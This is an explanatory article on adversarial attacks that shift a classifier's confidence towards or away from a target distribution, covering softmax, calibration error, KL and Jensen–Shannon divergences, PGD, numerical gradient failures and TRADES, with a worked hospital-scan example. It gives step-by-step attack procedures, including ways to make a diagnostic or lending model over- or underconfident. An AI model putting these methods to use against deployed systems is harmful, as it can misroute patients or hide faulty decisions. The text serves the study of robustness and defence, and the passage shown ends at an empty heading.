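# Adversarial attacks that change a model's confidence by pushing its output towards or away from a target distribution

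## What is a model's confidence, and why would anyone attack it?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model's output worse. Most research concerns attacks that change the answer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, an attack might make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. But a classifier also gives every class a probability, and an attacker can try to change those probabilities instead. The attacker picks a target distribution, measures how far the model's output is from it, and alters the input to reduce or increase that distance. Depending on the target and the direction, the attack makes the model less confident, more confident or wrong.

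The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 and the gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013, when two teams discovered it independently. Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer are more recent. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, NeurIPS 2021) presented a general attack of this kind.

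### From raw scores to confidence

Take a hospital that runs a classifier on scans of suspicious tissue, with three classes: benign, malignant and inflamed. For one scan the last layer of the network produces three raw scores, the logits, z = (1.95, 0.69, 0). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the output distribution is p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). This distribution depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves p unchanged.

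The predicted class is the one with the highest probability on the unaltered scan, here benign. Malignant and inflamed are the non-predicted classes. Confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any class on the current input, here 0.70. An attack may make a different class the most probable, and the confidence is then that class's probability.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Softmax does not guarantee this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same image collection. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but far too confident. The researchers' explanation is that a large network,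 once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them, though they do not claim causation.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins Bₘ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

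ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose the hospital checks ten predictions against biopsies, using bins of width 0.1. Five have confidence 0.92, and four of those are right, a gap of 0.12. The other five have confidence 0.70, and three are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.11.

Now an attacker lowers the first five confidences from 0.92 to 0.55 without changing any label. The gap in that group becomes |0.80 − 0.55| = 0.25 and the ECE rises to 0.175, while accuracy stays at seven in ten. A milder attack that lowered them only to 0.80 would reduce the ECE to 0.05, because the model was overconfident to begin with. An attack on confidence can therefore succeed without making calibration worse, and we can learn little about any one patient from an average over many predictions.

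### Measuring the distance to a target

An attacker who wants to steer p needs a number for how far it lies from the target distribution q. The common choices come from information theory and start from surprise. If an outcome with probability pₖ occurs, its surprise is −ln pₖ, which is 0.36 for benign in the running example and 2.30 for inflamed. Entropy is the expected surprise, in the description of Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

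H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The example's entropy is 0.802 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (base 2 gives bits). Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability. Its upper limit is the logarithm of the number of outcomes (*On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, 2019), so with three classes it cannot exceed ln 3 = 1.099, the value for a uniform distribution.

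Entropy and confidence are different measures of doubt. The outputs (0.70, 0.30, 0) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) have the same confidence, 0.70, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.82. An attack can therefore raise one measure and leave the other unchanged.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions a and b:

KL(a‖b) = Σₖ aₖ ln(aₖ / bₖ)

The KL divergence KL(a‖b) is the average extra surprise for someone who expects b while the outcomes follow a. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions generally changes its value, so an attacker has two possible objectives for each target. Forward KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the target distribution q, and reverse KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the model's output p. Papers list the two distributions in either order, so the formula shows which objective is meant more reliably than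 the name does.

Forward and reverse KL can behave very differently. With a uniform target and a nearly certain output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), forward KL is 1.98 and reverse KL is 0.99. As the two small probabilities shrink towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, whereas reverse KL never exceeds ln 3.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

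JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Nielsen gives its main attraction: it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693, even when the two distributions share no outcome at all.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is the average surprise at the model's probabilities when outcomes follow the target. It splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The attacker controls p and holds q fixed, so H(q) is a constant, and moving the cross-entropy is the same as moving the forward KL. For the hospital's scan, three possible targets give these values:

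| Target q | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.075 | 1.423 |
| One-hot on malignant (0, 1, 0) | 1.609 | infinite | 0.423 | 1.609 |

A one-hot target puts all its probability on a single class. Its entropy is zero, so forward KL and cross-entropy both equal −ln p, where p is the model's probability for that class. If p is 0.20, both are −ln 0.20 = 1.609. Ordinary adversarial attacks are thus special cases of attacks on the output distribution. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong answer by lowering the forward KL to a one-hot target on that answer. An untargeted attack with the usual loss raises the forward KL from a one-hot target on the true class. Reverse KL is useless with a one-hot target because it is infinite if the model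 gives any probability to the other classes.

Some training methods also use softer targets. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing, which mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution to keep a network from growing too confident. The paper uses the same split of cross-entropy to show that the extra penalty amounts to the forward KL to uniform. It adds that the output's entropy would measure something similar but not equivalent. This is because entropy corresponds to the reverse KL, as in the table, where KL(p‖uniform) = ln 3 − H(p) = 1.099 − 0.802 = 0.297.

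### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the input, because an attacker who could replace the scan altogether would not need to compute a perturbation. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each input value separately. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, allow 8/255 on small photographs, so each colour value can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The smallest budget that Galil and El-Yaniv test, 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, is about an eighth of one step. Rounding to whole steps would remove most of a change that small, so the attacker has to feed numbers directly to the model.

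Within the budget, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. For a divergence D between output and target it runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower D.
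3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that helps: up the gradient to push the output away from the target, down the gradient to pull it closer.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by cutting off any change larger than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and if there is time, begin again from other random points.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and the sign chosen according to the goal:

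xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ ± α · sign(∇ₓD) )

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. To find out how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated inputs with a far higher loss. Their tests used cross-entropy to the true label, and the final losses may or may not be as similar for other divergences and targets, whose gradients differ.

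PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or none beyond the ability to submit queries. Grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testing against them shows how a system performs in the worst case.

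Attacks on confidence also depend on what the service returns. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries if the service returns probabilities, but can't see the confidence they want to change if it returns only the label. Galil and El-Yaniv avoid this problem by crafting the perturbation on other networks, an ensemble of ten in their experiments, and relying on it to work on the target network too.

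### Four outcomes and who bears them

Confidence is worth attacking because people act on it. Guo and colleagues write that control should pass to a human doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. Such a rule can greatly reduce the model's errors. In an example from Galil and El-Yaniv, an image classifier is right about 95% of the time, but about 99.5% of the time when it sets aside the 20% of images on which it is least confident.

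Suppose the hospital accepts any answer whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the other scans to a doctor. An attack can keep or change the label, and it can lower or raise the confidence. The effect of each combination depends on where the threshold is set.

| Attack on the scan | Output (benign, malignant, inflamed) | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | accepted as benign | sent to a doctor |
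| Label kept, confidence down | (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | sent to a doctor | sent to a doctor |
| Label kept, confidence up | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | accepted as benign | accepted as benign |
| Label changed, confidence down | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | sent to a doctor | sent to a doctor |
| Label changed, confidence up | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | accepted as malignant | accepted as malignant |

The second row is an underconfidence attack. With the lower threshold, the hospital would have accepted the model's answer, but the attack sends the scan to a doctor. Reviewing one such scan takes a few minutes, but a thousand would overload the department and delay the patients who really need a second look. With the higher threshold, the attack has no effect on this scan because it was going to the doctor anyway.

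The overconfidence attack in the third row harms the patient only when the model's answer is wrong. If the tissue is malignant, the higher threshold would have sent the scan to a doctor, and the attack removes that check. If the tissue is benign, the attack saves the time a review would have taken. An attacker who wants to do harm this way therefore has to know, or guess well, which predictions are wrong.

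When the label changes but the confidence falls, the doctor still sees the scan, with a misleading suggestion attached. Reviewing it takes up the doctor's time, and the suggestion may sway the reading. The last row shows the classic adversarial example in its most dangerous form, where no one reviews the wrong answer. In this case a healthy patient faces treatment for cancer, and the reverse error would send a sick patient home.

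Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, sort the two label-preserving attacks by the security property they damage. Attacks that cause overconfidence undermine integrity, because bad answers pass as reliable, while those that cause underconfidence undermine availability, because users come to disregard a system that is unsure of everything. Calling the second kind an availability attack fits NIST's definition, a disruption of timely and reliable access to a service, although NIST's own example at the deployment stage is an attack that increases a model's energy use and response time.

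Changing a model's confidence can be easier than changing its answer, and harder to detect. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine someone who wants to bankrupt a lending company and so makes its model confident about applicants who will default. The company would notice the drop in accuracy if the attacker flipped labels, but accuracy stays the same if the attack keeps every label. Such an attack also needs a smaller perturbation, since the input does not have to cross the boundary between two classes. It can also partly succeed, whereas an attempt to flip a label fails if it falls just short. Monitoring calibration as well as accuracy helps detect these attacks, but Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker can then disturb the calibration on purpose so that the operators take the model out of service.

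Systems that divide work this way are already in use. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes the inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and none appeared to have used gradients or any other optimisation.

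## How does a divergence become an attack?

Once the attacker has chosen a target distribution q, a divergence D and a direction, the attack is an optimisation problem over the perturbation δ:

minimise (or maximise) D(q, p(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid input

Here p(x + δ) is the output distribution on the altered input, and D is forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon. The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range for an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes the ordinary attack in the same form, with a loss on the true label in place of D. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so the attacker searches for a good one with PGD.

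### The steps of the attack

1. Choose the target q, for example the uniform distribution if the aim is to lower confidence.
2. Choose the divergence, and decide whether to lower it (to approach the target) or raise it (to move away).
3. Choose a starting point, either the original input or a random point within the budget. If q is the clean prediction, the start has to be random, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original input.
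4. Take one PGD step of size α along the sign of the gradient of D, in the direction chosen in step 2, and bring the result back within the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Keep the new input if it has the best value of D so far. If the attack must preserve the label, ignore inputs on which another class has come first.
6. Stop after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as the output meets the attacker's goal, such as a confidence below the hospital's threshold. Otherwise go back to step 4.

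The step size α makes a large difference. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step, the loss levels off after a few iterations of PGD. Their variant, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check improved the objective, or if neither the step size nor the best value has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best input found so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of 43 models. The halving rule depends only on whether the objective improves, so an attacker can use it with any of the divergences here.

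### The gradient at the logits

The gradient in step 4 has two factors for each class k:

∇ₓD = Σₖ (∂D/∂zₖ) · ∇ₓzₖ

The first factor measures how the divergence changes with the logit zₖ and depends only on p, q and the choice of D. The second measures how the logit changes with the pixels and depends only on the network. Choosing a different divergence therefore changes only the first factor.

For forward KL, only the part −Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ depends on the model. Since ln pⱼ = zⱼ − ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), raising zₖ changes ln pⱼ at the rate 1 − pₖ if j = k and −pₖ otherwise. Adding up over all classes, with the target's probabilities summing to 1, gives

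∂KL(q‖p)/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

For reverse KL, write rⱼ = ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), so that the divergence is Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Its derivative with respect to pⱼ is rⱼ + 1. The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes cancel. Softmax changes pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pₖ) if j = k and −pⱼpₖ otherwise, which leaves

∂KL(p‖q)/∂zₖ = pₖ (ln(pₖ/qₖ) − KL(p‖q))

The bracket compares the log-ratio of one class with the average log-ratio, and pₖ weights the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence works the same way, except that the average distribution m = ½(p + q) itself moves with p. The extra terms cancel, and the derivative with respect to pⱼ is ½ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ). Hence

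∂JS(p, q)/∂zₖ = ½ pₖ (ln(pₖ/mₖ) − KL(p‖m))

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives all three formulas, with p and q swapped. Each gradient sums to zero over the classes because adding the same number to every logit leaves the output unchanged.

In the hospital's example the output is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for benign, malignant and inflamed. Suppose the attacker wants to bring it closer to uniform and could change the logits directly, by subtracting the gradient once:

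| Divergence | Value | Gradient at the logits | Output after one unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.324 | (0.367, −0.133, −0.233) | (0.578, 0.272, 0.150) |
| Reverse KL | 0.297 | (0.312, −0.162, −0.150) | (0.593, 0.272, 0.135) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.075 | (0.079, −0.037, −0.043) | (0.675, 0.216, 0.109) |

All three lower the benign logit and raise the other two, but they divide the increase differently. Forward KL raises the inflamed logit most, because that class's probability is furthest below its target of one third. Reverse KL raises the malignant logit slightly more than the inflamed one, because it weights each class by its current probability.

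A real attack changes the input, so it can produce only the logit changes that the network allows. Take a toy scan with two pixels. Brightening the first by one unit changes the three logits by (−10, 2, −4), and brightening the second by one unit changes them by (3, 6, −6). The dot product of each change with the forward-KL gradient is −3.0 for the first pixel and 1.7 for the second, so the attacker brightens the first and darkens the second. With a budget of 0.03 for each pixel, the logits change by (−0.39, −0.12, 0.06). The unit step on the logits above would have raised the malignant logit, but this attack lowers it because no permitted change to these two pixels produces that step. The output becomes (0.626, 0.234, 0.140), and the forward KL to uniform drops from 0.324 to 0.197, compared with 0.150 for the unit step.

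### When the model is almost certain

The formulas differ most when one class has nearly all the probability. The next table shows the gradient for the benign logit as the model's confidence increases, with the target still uniform. The gradients for the other two logits add up to the same amount with the opposite sign.

| Output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.367 | 0.312 | 0.079 |
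| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.647 | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.666 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |

Forward KL keeps a strong gradient because pₖ − qₖ approaches −qₖ for every class whose predicted probability approaches zero. In the other two formulas, the factor pₖ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the gradient for those classes goes to zero. The gradient for the top class also goes to zero, because its log-ratio makes up almost all of the average and the bracket approaches zero.

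*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the same effect in a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. Before training, the small model's probability for the recorded token was at least 0.8 too low at 3.83% of the positions in the text where the two models disagreed strongly. Training on reverse KL raised this share to 4.48%, although it reduced the milder gaps. Adding forward KL at the fifth of positions with the greatest disagreement lowered the share to 2.79%. Training changes the weights rather than the input, but the gradient at the logits is the same.

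Forward KL has this advantage only if q gives weight to classes the model gives almost no probability. An ordinary untargeted attack on a correct answer raises the forward KL from a one-hot distribution on the true class. When the model gives that class a probability of 0.9998, the gradient p − q is (−0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0001), which is even smaller than the reverse-KL gradient in the table.

PGD can still work when the gradient is small, because its update uses only the gradient's sign. In exact arithmetic, a gradient of 0.0018 moves the pixels as far as one of 0.666. With two classes, all three divergences give identical steps, because their gradients are all multiples of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A vanishing gradient is a problem when it is no larger than the rounding errors in the computation, or when the attacker adds the divergence to a second objective whose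 gradient is much larger.

With three or more classes, the divergences also lead to different outputs. The budget usually keeps the attacker from reaching the target exactly, so the choice of divergence determines which reachable output is best. Suppose the target is (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) and the closest outputs the attacker can reach are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). Forward KL is 0.42 for the first and 0.82 for the second, so minimising it gives an unsure model that still predicts benign. Reverse KL is 0.90 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so minimising it gives a model that confidently predicts malignant. Amos calls forward KL typically mode-covering (it spreads probability over all the classes likely under the target) and reverse KL often mode-seeking (it concentrates probability on one part of the target).

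A weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence can interpolate between forward and reverse KL. It uses the mixture m = wq + (1 − w)p, with weights w on KL(q‖m) and 1 − w on KL(p‖m). Divided by w(1 − w), it approaches forward KL as w goes to 0 and reverse KL as w goes to 1.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Computers store only a limited number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 changes nothing. This causes trouble when the output is saturated, when it nearly equals the target, and when the target contains a zero.

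A softmax is saturated when the top probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this softmax collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) measures how far a model is from collapse by its margin, which is the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives the margin above which collapse occurs as b · ln 2, where b is the number of significant bits. This threshold is 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in deep learning), 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

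An attacker wants to raise the cross-entropy to the first class when the logits are (9, −9, −9), which gives a margin of 17.3. The true gradient is about (−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸, but standard 32-bit code returns zero for the first entry and keeps the other two. The attack still pushes the other logits up but no longer pushes the top one down. Once the margin reaches a threshold between 88 and 103, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers, the other two probabilities become zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the input stops moving.

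A model can reach this state without being any more accurate, because multiplying all its logits by 1,000 saturates the softmax without changing any decision. Croce and Hein tested a defended classifier in this state on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect until they divided the logits by a constant. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for a security-testing library, shows the same failure on a network trained by defensive distillation, an early defence. After 200 steps of PGD with the usual loss, the network still classified all three test digits correctly. When the loss was the difference between two logits, the attack fooled the network on all three. This example illustrates the mechanism, though three images are too few to evaluate the defence in general.

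An attack that minimises forward KL to uniform largely avoids this problem. Even if the computed output is exactly (1, 0, 0), the gradient of forward KL is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), while that of reverse KL is zero at best. If the code takes the logarithm of the rounded probability, it multiplies zero by infinity and returns "not a number", so attackers compute the logarithms directly from the logits.

When the output is close to the target, p − q is hard to compute accurately because it is a difference between two almost equal numbers. Barron and colleagues changed two of the logits (2, 1, 0) by one ten-millionth and compared the computed gradient with its exact value. The standard code made the second entry nearly three times too small and gave the third the wrong sign. It can also return a non-zero gradient when the two sets of logits are identical. PGD makes this worse because it takes the sign of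 the gradient, which turns even a tiny rounding error into a full step.

Amos shows that reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and entropy have similar faults. For example, with the logits (0, 10⁻⁸), the computed entropy is accurate but its gradient rounds to zero. Barron and colleagues' remedy computes p − q from the differences between the logits, before anything is rounded to a probability, and Amos adapts it to the other divergences. Amos's version can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so the code needs to switch to the ordinary formula in that case. Maaz found that Barron and colleagues' corrected softmax returns "not a number" for the gradient at extreme logits such as (10³⁰⁸, −10³⁰⁸), and fixed the error.

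This second fault is probably minor for attacks on images. It affects the first step away from the clean prediction, where a random start avoids it, and the last small adjustments towards a target, which hardly change the confidence.

Reverse KL is infinite for any target that contains a zero, not just one-hot targets, because softmax gives every class some probability. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) therefore assumes, when deriving the gradient of reverse KL, that the target is positive wherever the model's output is.

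The attacker can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. For the hospital's scan, reverse KL is 3.44 with a target of (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) and 5.28 with a target of (0.0005, 0.999, 0.0005), although the two targets would look the same to any user. Forward KL avoids this problem because a class with qₖ = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Jensen–Shannon divergence also avoids it, which is partly why Englesson and Azizpour (2021) chose it as a training loss in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*.

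### How much gradient error weakens an attack

Two studies tried to measure the effect of these errors. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu scaled the logits so that the gap between the two largest equalled a chosen value T, then computed the relative error of the cross-entropy gradient in 16-bit arithmetic. The error was smallest near T = 1. It rose slowly as T approached zero, and reached 100% once T passed 16.6, where the exponential of −T becomes zero in that format. A 100-step PGD attack was strongest where the error was smallest and weakened as the error grew.

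Their remedy is to rescale the logits before the softmax, at every step:

loss = cross-entropy(T · z/Δ, y), with T = 1 and y the true class

The code treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Rescaling lowered accuracy most on the saturated classifier from Croce and Hein's experiment, whose gaps run into the thousands. That classifier got 81.30% of unaltered test images right and 79.12% under PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy, so it looked almost immune. PGD with the rescaled loss reduced its accuracy to 40.06%, close to the 39.77% reached by the strongest known combination of attacks. On the other eighteen CIFAR-10 defences with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

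The floating-point explanation is convincing for the saturated model but weaker for the others, where the gap rarely exceeds 10. If rounding were the cause, higher precision should help, but Yu and Xu got nearly the same PGD results in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and concluded that more precision is no solution. A simpler reading is that much of the gain comes from how rescaling changes the weight the attack gives each class. With logits of (20, 10, 0), the gradient gives the runner-up about 22,000 times the weight of the third class. After rescaling to (2, 1, 0), the ratio is only 2.7, so the attack can make progress through either class. PGD also became stronger as Yu and Xu let more classes contribute to the gradient, which fits this reading.

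Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, set out to explain why T = 1 works. They derive an upper bound on the relative error for targeted and untargeted attacks, each before and after the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the bound is proportional to

1 / (c · (1 − p₁))

where c is the factor that multiplies the logits and p₁ is the top probability after scaling. A small c makes the denominator small, and so does a large one, because p₁ then approaches 1. The best value lies in between. With two classes it corresponds to a gap of about 1.28, not far from the value the earlier study had found by trial. For a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the bound keeps falling as c grows, until the smallest relevant probability rounds to zero.

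The bound assumes the same absolute rounding error for numbers of every size. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero than near 1, so the bound can greatly overstate the error in small gradients.

The 2025 remedy recalculates the best factor before every step. This made little difference in the experiments. Compared with a fixed T = 1, it lowered the accuracy of the attacked models by less than 0.2 percentage points, but on both ImageNet models the attack was slightly weaker. The researchers ran only untargeted attacks, so they did not test their analysis of targeted ones. Both studies used only cross-entropy to a single class, and neither measured the error for soft targets, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon.

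Rescaling the logits can change which distribution the attack reaches. If the attacker halves the logits and steers the rescaled output to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the model's real output is (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). A uniform target needs no adjustment, since equal logits remain equal at any scale. For any other target q without zeros, the attacker has to rescale the logarithms of q by the same factor and apply softmax to the result.

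Other remedies drop the target distribution. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio, which subtracts the largest other logit from the true class's logit and divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Shifting or scaling the logits doesn't change the ratio. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026) combines it with cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-100 model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 44.06% with cross-entropy and 39.59% with the ratio. Initialising the attack with cross-entropy and then switching to the ratio reduced accuracy to 39.00%, while the opposite order gave 43.01%. A targeted attack tried against several classes in turn reached 38.81% but took almost six times as long. These losses are good at changing the label, but they contain no target distribution, so an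 attacker who wants to set the confidence to a chosen level still needs a divergence.

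## What happens when the output is pushed away from the model's own clean prediction?

An attacker who doesn't know the right answer can still use the model's own output on the unaltered input, p(x), as the target distribution. To push the output away from it, the attacker solves

maximise KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is forward KL with q fixed at p(x) while δ changes. The formula doesn't use the true label, so the attack works on unlabelled images. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) uses it as one of four objectives for testing detectors of adversarial examples.

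The objective rewards any large change in the output, including changes that do the prediction no harm. For the hospital's scan, with its clean output of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the four attacked outputs from the first section score as follows:

| Attacked output | Effect | KL from the clean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | label kept, confidence down | 0.128 |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | label changed, confidence down | 0.189 |
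| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | label kept, confidence up | 0.338 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | label changed, confidence up | 1.616 |

Making the model 95% sure of its original answer scores higher than changing the answer to malignant at 45%.

### From virtual adversarial training to TRADES

The objective began as a way to train classifiers from few labels. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that finds the small perturbation that changes a model's output most, then trains the model to give the same output with and without it. The method can use unlabelled images because the model's own prediction replaces the missing label, which is why it is called "virtual". *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a fuller account, reports an error rate of 14.87% on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images,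 compared with 18.56% when using random perturbations instead.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the idea into a defence called TRADES. Its training loss has two parts:

cross-entropy(y, p(x)) + β · max KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ))

The first part of the training loss rewards correct answers on clean images. The second part penalises the largest change in output that an attack can find within the budget, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased a small network's accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%, but lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 91.31% to 81.72%. With β = 6, a larger network reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method, which trains on attacks against the true label.

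### Why the attack cannot start at the clean input

When δ = 0, the output and the target are both p(x), so the gradient of forward KL with respect to the logits, p − q, is exactly zero. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also zero for any network, and PGD started there never moves the input unless rounding errors make the computed gradient nonzero.

Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value, about a quarter of one colour step. This makes p − q slightly different from zero. PGD then pushes the output further from the clean prediction, using ten steps of 0.007 in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

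Nonzero gradients can still be useless to an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten models trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. Seven of them looked far more robust than they were. One kept 28.72% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. For a normal model, the figures were 24.41% and 20.27%. An attack that uses no gradients also did better than PGD on the faulty model, which is a typical sign of gradient masking, where the gradients near an input no longer lead to the adversarial examples that exist there.

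During training, one faulty model was sometimes more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping it. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the perturbations that maximise KL. When they generated the perturbations from the true label instead, the problem disappeared, though clean accuracy was about three percentage points lower than in normal TRADES runs. None of the ten models trained with β = 6 was faulty, so the right settings can also prevent the problem.

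### The Fisher approximation

The first derivative is zero at the clean input, so the second derivative determines how quickly KL grows. Let gₖ be the gradient of ln pₖ with respect to the input, and Hₖ the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation,

ln pₖ(x + δ) ≈ ln pₖ(x) + gₖᵀδ + ½ δᵀHₖδ

Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ −(Σₖ pₖgₖ)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(Σₖ pₖHₖ)δ

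The first sum is zero, because pₖgₖ is the gradient of pₖ and the probabilities always add up to 1. For the second sum, differentiating ln pₖ twice gives pₖHₖ = ∇²pₖ − pₖgₖgₖᵀ, and the ∇²pₖ terms cancel for the same reason. This leaves

KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the input, and δᵀFδ is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each class weighted by its probability.

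In a model with two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two logits, and F for that difference is p(1 − p). With p = 0.7 and a change of 0.5 in the difference, the approximation gives ½ × 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.026. The exact value is 0.028 if the change lowers the confidence and 0.024 if it raises it. The approximation gives the same value in both directions because it squares the change.

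### Confident predictions

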